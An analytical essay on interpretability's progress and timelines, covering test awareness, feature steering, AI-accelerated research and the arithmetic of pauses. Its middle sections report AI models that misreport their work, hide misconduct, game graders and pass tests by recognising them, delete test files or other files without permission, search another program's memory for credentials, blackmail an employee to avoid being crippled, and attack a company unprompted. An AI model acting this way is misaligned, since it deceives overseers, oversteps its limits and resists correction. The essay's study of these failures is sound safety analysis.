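Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to hope for full reverse-engineering. By July 2025, when Wiblin interviewed him for a podcast, he saw interpretability as one useful method among several. Wiblin suggests in his summary that picking up 90 percent of the concepts a model is using, 90 percent of the time, should help people get by if other methods cover the rest. Together, these figures give an 81 percent chance of picking up a given concept at a given moment. Watching for longer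 will catch nearly everything if the misses are random, but not if the tools always miss the same tenth of concepts, which could include a dangerous one.

At the end of November 2025, Nanda's team set out its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and he presented it the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had been disappointed by progress on full reverse-engineering, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct a model's activity with significant errors, and networks designed to be readable show no sign of becoming efficient enough to compete with frontier models. The team now picks a problem that matters for AGI, finds a measurable version of it in today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. On the 80,000 Hours podcast page, Nanda calls himself a convert to probes, which are simple classifiers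 that detect one concept in a model's activity.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* aims for work that will be useful within about ten years, and it gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. It doesn't call for an end to ambitious work. In the replies, one commenter objects that planning for impact steers people away from major discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another answers that most progress comes from small improvements. The history of CRISPR partly supports each side. Biologists noticed its odd repeated sequences in *E. coli* in 1987 with no thought of medicine, and nobody planning to cure sickle-cell disease would have funded that work. But turning the discovery into a gene-editing tool took 25 years, which is too slow for anyone who expects AGI within ten.

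Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less by reading what they write. Both teams are in effect betting that partial understanding will be enough, or that full understanding would come too late. If partial understanding isn't enough, they have made full understanding less likely to arrive on time, because fewer people are working on it.

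Amodei's view that every advance helps fits this approach. He is clearly right about known faults, since each new detector can catch something people would otherwise miss. The benefit is less certain for hidden faults, because checking 90 percent of a model doesn't make a dangerous surprise less likely if the fault is more likely to be in the part nobody can check.

### Did the model know it was being tested?

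The best evidence that partial understanding can help with safety comes from models that recognise safety tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, used it as a direction for test awareness, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8 percent. Their understanding of the model was very incomplete, but it was enough to show that the zero was misleading.

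Anthropic did more of this work on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two ways of looking for awareness of being tested that the model didn't mention. One was a probe, built by comparing the model's activity on prompts that called a situation a test with its activity on prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. The other was an interpreter model that put the activity into words. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the interpreter, so Anthropic based its figures mainly on the interpreter.

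In Anthropic's main behavioural tests, 7.6 percent of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, usually unspoken, and another 9.4 percent were ambiguous. About 29 percent of conversations contained some unspoken awareness. As a check, the researchers looked at about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions inside the company and found awareness in only seven. This suggests the interpreter was not simply reporting awareness regardless of context, although the coding sessions also differed from the tests in subject and stakes.

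The researchers then suppressed test awareness in an early version of the model. It became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but deception and power-seeking changed little, and it still misbehaved less than the older Claude Opus 4.6 did without suppression. This is only partly reassuring because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows whether the suppression removed 1 percent of the awareness or all of it, so nobody knows how the model would behave with none.

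In one episode, Anthropic asked the model to do a task without using macros, which are small programs inside a document. The model used them anyway and wrote at the top of its code that it had not. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but the interpreter described the line as a trick to get past automatic checks. In another episode, the model deleted a test file after being told not to modify any, and the interpreter's descriptions mentioned worry about being penalised for it. A sparse autoencoder applied to that episode showed no feature for awareness of a grader, perhaps because it was too small to have learned one. The researchers did not test whether the hidden reasoning caused the behaviour in either case.

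### Changing what you only partly understand

Detecting a problem is safer than trying to remove it. Astral Codex Ten reports that Mythos Preview became more aggressive when Anthropic blocked features for security risks and unsafe code, because those features had been part of thoughts such as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". That would parallel the heart drugs, but Anthropic's own account of its experiment is different.

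In the session the researchers studied, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the result with a digital signature. The model lacked the necessary credentials, so it searched for them in the memory of another running program. The researchers replayed the session while turning a feature for "unsafe and risky code" up or down. When they turned it down, the model searched for credentials less and tried ordinary methods. When they turned it up, the model also searched less, but because it often declared the task unsafe and refused.

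In some other settings, turning up a feature of this kind moderately made the bad behaviour more common, and only a larger increase led to refusals. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and disapproval of it, so that a small increase evokes the action and the disapproval prevails only after a large one. The label "unsafe and risky code" was accurate, but the researchers could not tell from it whether to turn the feature up or down.

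More surprisingly, when the researchers pushed the model towards calm states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", it deliberated less and took more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Pushing it towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Yet in another Anthropic experiment, which Astral Codex Ten describes, making a Claude model calmer made it less likely to blackmail an employee who planned to cripple it. A developer who relied on the blackmail result and kept every model calm might have repeated the cardiologists' mistake by making other destructive actions more likely.

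Anthropic's researchers avoided that mistake by measuring what the model did as well as which features were active. Medicine uses the same method, which lets people use interventions they can't fully explain. The measurements have to be repeated after further training, though, because the researchers found that the effect of an individual feature often changed. An adjustment that is safe in one version of a model may not be safe in the next.

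### A patient that can mislead the doctor

Doctors could test treatments without understanding how they worked because being observed doesn't change a disease or a drug's effects. Extra heartbeats continue during a trial, and a harmful drug kills patients at the same rate whether or not anyone is counting. A capable model may recognise a test and behave well because of it, which makes testing without understanding mechanisms less reliable for AI. Amodei compares relying on a model's outward behaviour to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

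Even an honest trial has trouble with rare faults. If a fault occurs at random in a fraction r of cases, the chance of seeing it at least once in n tests is:

chance = 1 − (1 − r)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in a fraction r of sessions, a tester has to check about 3 ÷ r sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found early versions of Mythos Preview clearly covering up their own misbehaviour in fewer than one in a million coding sessions, so a tester would have to check at least three million sessions of ordinary use to have that chance of seeing one case. Testers can do better by creating situations that tempt a model to misbehave, but a model is also most likely to recognise those situations as tests.

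Looking inside the model helps with this, because it can reveal what the model's behaviour doesn't show. An early version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a problem in records it had been told not to read. It submitted the answer but widened its margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. As it did so, features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. The model had misled the user, but there was no sign that it had tried to mislead the instruments used to look inside it. This is limited reassurance, because a successful attempt would leave no sign either.

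Medicine's nearest equivalent is drug resistance, which spreads by selection: penicillin kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply. Similarly, if developers penalise a model whenever a probe detects dishonesty, training favours any change that avoids the penalty, including representing dishonesty in a way the probe can't detect. Anthropic says it never used feature activity as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, which should help to keep its detectors working. A commenter on Gao's post thinks this kind of evasion limits how useful pragmatic methods can become. The commenter also thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to evade, because researchers could correct the cause of a fault instead of training against a signal.

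A dangerous model may also have no plot to detect. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a model could be disposed to seize power without ever having thought about it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Someone who inspected the model before the opportunity arose would find no such plan. To rule out the disposition, they would have to predict how the model would behave in circumstances it had never met.

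AI companies do not hold themselves to that standard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in all contexts is very unlikely, and that the expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low. It also relies on other safeguards to limit damage if something goes wrong. It lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and may have stronger hidden abilities.

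Partial understanding can support an argument like this as long as models are bad at hiding their faults. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was not capable enough of deception to invalidate the evidence about its safety. By October the company was warning investors that more capable models had become better at getting round oversight, including by concealing misaligned goals, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*. How much understanding safety requires therefore depends on how well a model can deceive. Detectors for known faults may be enough for a model that cannot fool them, but if a model can, researchers would have to understand it well enough to rule out hidden faults.

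## How much time there is, and whether automated research arrives early enough

If interpretability began in 2014 and took a century, it would finish in 2114. Even cautious forecasters expect very powerful AI decades before then, so the premise that AI will arrive much sooner is the easiest of the four to accept. AI systems could speed up interpretability research enough for it to finish in time, but they are already speeding up the development of more powerful AI too.

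### Three deadlines

People who call AI "a few years away" may be thinking of different events. One is AI that automates AI research. Researchers use "full recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and building its own successor without people. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but a company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates behind it could be wrong, or that researchers could hit a bottleneck.

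Another event is the arrival of AI that exceeds human experts across most kinds of work. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" belongs here, since he has described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. In April 2025 he thought it could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. In February 2026 he said in Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* that progress was still roughly as he had expected. According to Mowshowitz's summary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei gave a 90 percent chance of the country of geniuses within ten years and thought it would probably take only a few.

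AI researchers as a group have expected a longer wait. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, if nothing disrupted scientific progress. That is a stricter standard than Amodei's, and the researchers answered before almost all the progress described here. The forecast date was thirteen years earlier than the 2060 given by a similar survey about a year before.

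The most important milestone for safety is AI that could cause a catastrophe if it were misaligned. In September 2026 Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of this within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. The swarm he described would take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Earlier in 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared what more capable agents could do if they were just as badly aligned.

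He estimates what such a swarm could do, without predicting that one will do it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026 were low.

All these dates fall before 2061, when interpretability would match Ingram's explanation of sickle-cell disease if it progressed at biology's pace. The estimate based on biology's fastest period ends in 2039, which is early enough for a deadline of 2047 but not for one in 2027 or 2028.

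### Amodei's bet and Anthropic's 2027 goal

Amodei bet on an "MRI for AI" in the same essay where he described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He imagines a check-up that would probably catch a wide range of faults, such as a tendency to lie or seek power, or a vulnerability to malicious prompts. Developers would scan a model, correct it with further training and scan it again, much as a doctor checks whether a treatment is working.

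His estimate of five to ten years puts the scan between April 2030 and April 2035. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the scan would come more than two years too late even at the early end of that range. To make up the difference, he suggested that if export controls on chips kept democracies one or two years ahead of China, they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before going on to truly powerful AI. By his dates, though, even a two-year lead would not quite be enough unless the scan arrived a little early or powerful AI a little late. He thought that without a lead, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown essentially impossible.

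Eric Ho of Goodfire agrees that there is a race and believes interpretability can win it, though he calls the timeline uncertain. He also concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers will ever be able to explain.

Amodei based his bet on the field's "current trajectory", but not everyone saw it the same way. Astral Codex Ten says that in 2024 and 2025 interpretability researchers went back to feeling "confused and miserable", because methods that had worked on very simple models failed on real ones. The new work on circuits impressed Amodei. If he was right to give it more weight than the setbacks, his bet is reasonable, but the trend depends too much on which results one counts to give a reliable date.

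Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Progress is hard to judge because nobody has a complete list of the problems a model might have. The company does not appear to have announced that it has met or abandoned the goal, but comments from late 2026 suggest it had a long way to go. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In October, Dean Ball wrote in *The Beauty of Something Grown* that interpretability was "very far from being solved", though he thought Cammarata's results might change that.

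Lindsey writes that, as of December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had put a lot of effort into investigating misbehaviour, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems. Interpretability can help explain what a model was "thinking" in such cases, but these investigations start after someone has noticed that something went wrong. To meet the 2027 goal, researchers would have to find most faults without already knowing that something had gone wrong.

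The goal is also getting harder to reach, since people can learn less from the reasoning that newer models write out. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as examples. The team's turn towards immediately useful work probably improves its chances with known faults, but it helps less with faults nobody has thought of.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research and development Claude was doing. Claude "led" 26 percent of it in August, up from almost nothing in February. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, "led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 90 percent of the work involved at least some collaboration with Claude, and around 30,000 agents were doing research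 and engineering. These figures describe who did the work and don't measure how much faster it went.

METR tried to measure how fast AI is progressing. It spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic with access to internal data and staff, and published its findings in November. The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

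Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is hard to square with a pace that had not quite doubled. One explanation is that AI helped with only part of the work. If it made that part 12 times faster, people would still have to be doing about 48 percent of the work at the old speed:

1 ÷ (0.48 + 0.52 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.9

The staff may also have overestimated, since the figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack. Or the pace may have been rising late in the year, in which case 1.9 understates it. A few months earlier, when staff were using an older model, they had reported a gain only half as large.

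Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The acceleration is clearer when METR includes unreleased Anthropic models. But METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

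Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

The finding still deserves some weight because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further, although Anthropic redacted this analysis too.

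All these measurements are of capabilities. Nobody has published a comparable figure for interpretability, so in Amodei's race between the two, we know roughly how fast capabilities are accelerating but very little about the pace of interpretability.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei made a much larger claim in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. If AI could do this for biology, it could perhaps do the same for interpretability, and the century in the timing argument would shrink to a decade.

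But the decade would begin only once powerful AI existed. Suppose powerful AI arrived in 2027, when interpretability still had 87 years of work left at biology's pace. At ten times that pace, researchers would finish in about 2036 instead of 2114, but people would still live for nearly nine years with AI they couldn't explain.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, Niko McCarty doubts that AI could compress biology this much without better ways to run experiments, because many of the bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells can take a week, and human cells divide only about once a day. Accidents also waste time. Researchers in one London laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment, and a robot that could not see the oily residue would have missed it. Amodei himself lists slow experiments and poor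 data among the main obstacles.

Neural network researchers mostly escape these problems, so AI might speed up interpretability more than biology. But McCarty's other objection, that cells are complex, also applies to networks. When scientists deleted the gene Akt1 in mice, about 40 percent of the animals died as newborns and the rest appeared entirely normal. He explains this by other proteins filling in for the missing one. Researchers who switch off part of a network face the same difficulty, because other parts may compensate and make the result misleading. Even if AI makes these experiments faster, someone still has to recognise when that has happened.

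McCarty also says that biologists' ability to read DNA has outpaced their ability to understand it. Interpretability researchers have been in that position from the start, since they could read every number in a network. For them, a tenfold speed-up would have to come from better ideas as well as more measurements.

### Help that arrives with the danger

The ordering problem is that the AI that could speed up interpretability most may be nearly the same AI that people need to understand. If so, its help will come too late to do much before the deadline.

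There seems to be some gap between when AI can help with research and when it could cause a catastrophe. METR found that AI was substantially speeding up Anthropic's research while the catastrophic risks from the July models were still low. McCandlish says METR also concluded that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training models. But if Amodei is right about 6 to 12 months, the gap may be closing quickly.

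AI also has to speed up interpretability more than it speeds up capabilities, or the two will finish in the same order. Suppose that at human pace, interpretability needs 30 more years and dangerous AI needs 6, so interpretability arrives 24 years late. If AI makes both ten times faster, interpretability will take 3 years and dangerous AI about 7 months. Interpretability will still be 2.4 years late. Nobody could realistically ask AI companies to wait 24 years, but a wait of 2.4 years is at least conceivable.

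Companies could change the order by giving interpretability a larger share of the agents and computers. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic devotes between 6 and 12 percent of its computing resources to safety monitoring, depending on the task. Monitoring agents at work is different from explaining how they work, so we can infer little about interpretability's share from this figure. But it suggests that a company could shift much more computing power to safety if it were willing to develop capabilities more slowly.

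People also have to decide which AI systems' findings to trust. Suppose an AI system reports that it has examined its successor and found no sign of deception. If people can't yet tell whether the first system is honest, its report is weak evidence. They could have an older, weaker model check the report, since they have had longer to test that model, but it may miss what a stronger model has hidden or got wrong.

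This worry applies even if AI systems aren't plotting anything. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways. Scripps News reports that the incidents included models concealing mistakes and fabricating a citation. If a human researcher did either, colleagues would stop trusting them and recheck their earlier work.

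One response is to make the first research systems trustworthy by simpler means, and only then use them to understand more powerful ones. *The Checklist*, an outline of what success at AI safety would involve, takes this approach. Its goal is to have largely solved alignment training for early transformative AI by the time AI can automate large parts of research. This works only if people can tell that the training has succeeded, which is easier while the systems are bad at deception.

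### When a pause helps most

A simple calculation shows how much depends on timing. Suppose interpretability has 30 years of work left at human pace. AI gives no help for two years and then makes the research ten times faster. The deadline comes at the end of the third year. By then researchers will have done:

2 + (10 × 1) = 12 years of work

Researchers are 18 years of work short. If AI companies stop improving capabilities for two years just before the deadline, and researchers use the AI they already have to keep working at ten times human pace, they add 20 years of work for a total of 32, which is enough.

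If the companies instead pause at the very beginning, the deadline moves back by the same two years, but so does the arrival of the AI that speeds up the research. Interpretability research proceeds at human pace during the pause. The total rises from 12 to 14, so the pause adds a tenth as much work as it would if taken later.

Amodei gives a related reason for rejecting early pauses. When a number of people called for one in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time could barely deceive anyone or act in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers needed more advanced models to study, whereas in the calculation above they need such models as assistants.

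The result is very sensitive to how much faster AI makes the work. If *s* is the speed-up in the third year, and everything else stays the same:

length of pause needed = (30 − 2 − s) ÷ s

| Speed-up after year 2 | Work done by the deadline | Late pause needed to finish |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 27 years |
| 2 times | 4 years | 13 years |
| 5 times | 7 years | 4.6 years |
| 10 times | 12 years | 1.8 years |
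| 20 times | 22 years | About 5 months |
| 28 times | 30 years | None |

If today's research agents can speed up the work by at most two to five times, as estimated earlier, a two-year pause would be far too short. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a forum post, asks whether safety needs 10 to 30 years of serial research, and whether Anthropic is prepared for pauses of ten years or more. The top row of the table shows the worst version of that possibility, in which AI adds workers but can't speed up any step.

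Companies could also slow down without stopping. If they halved the pace of capabilities work in the third year, that year's work would take two years, and interpretability would gain ten years of work. To gain the full 18 years, they would have to slow capabilities work to about 36 percent of its original pace.

A late pause is more valuable but also harder to get right. Someone has to recognise that the deadline is near, and a mistake of a few months matters when one year contains ten years' worth of research. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Recognition can also be delayed. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but METR published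 the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

The pause would also depend on the kind of AI that made it necessary. Companies that stopped because they didn't trust their most capable model would run thousands of copies of a similar one to find out whether they should trust it. They could use an earlier, safer model, but that would probably speed up the research less and make the pause longer.

### Calls to slow down

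In September 2026, Amodei changed his mind about slowing down, because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists interpretability among his intended uses for the extra time, along with alignment, testing and more careful operations. In the calculation above, two more years would be enough with a tenfold speed-up but not with a fivefold one.

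His proposal, "pacing the frontier", would not halt the training of new models. He first wants every leading company to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic committed to without waiting for its rivals. He then wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Infobae notes that the companies would need an exemption from American antitrust law even to discuss such limits.

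In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that the law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, with up to 20 years in prison for developers who violate a ban on artificial superintelligence, according to Scripps News.

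Companies' pauses so far have been much shorter than a year. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run while it added new safeguards. Even if interpretability research ran ten times faster, two weeks would give researchers only about five months of work at human pace, a small part of 18 years. The main benefit was probably time to build safeguards around the model, which can reduce the danger without explaining what goes on inside it.

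### Objections to pacing

Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all welcomed Amodei's September proposal. But President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Beijing called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", and a Chinese state newspaper described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also disagreed with the call to slow down.

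The risk that a rival will catch up is a serious objection to a pause, because a pause by one country delays dangerous AI only if other countries are behind. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models from theft, so that American companies have a lead that lets them slow down. But the restrictions also contribute to Beijing's suspicion, and his third step needs Beijing's cooperation. If the lead is short, it may run out before AI can help much with interpretability.

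The value of a pause doesn't depend on the motives of whoever suggests it. Some people think Amodei's essay was marketing, since Anthropic was preparing to go public. That would be a reason to doubt that the company will keep its promises, but its record is more relevant than its motives. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats complaints by the critic Nathan Calvin, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control.

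Infobae similarly says of the proposal that Anthropic promised to do only one thing alone, which was to let outsiders watch, and that every step that would slow it down depends on somebody else. The outsiders' access has also been more limited than it first sounded. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access that employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. Without good access, evaluators will find it harder to tell when a late pause should begin.

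Passing laws also takes time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. A law that takes two years to pass would miss a 2027 deadline, while a 2047 deadline would leave time for several laws and a good deal of interpretability research before anyone has to pause.

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out. A reliable interpretability scan would be one way, but by Amodei's estimate it may not exist until 2030 or later.
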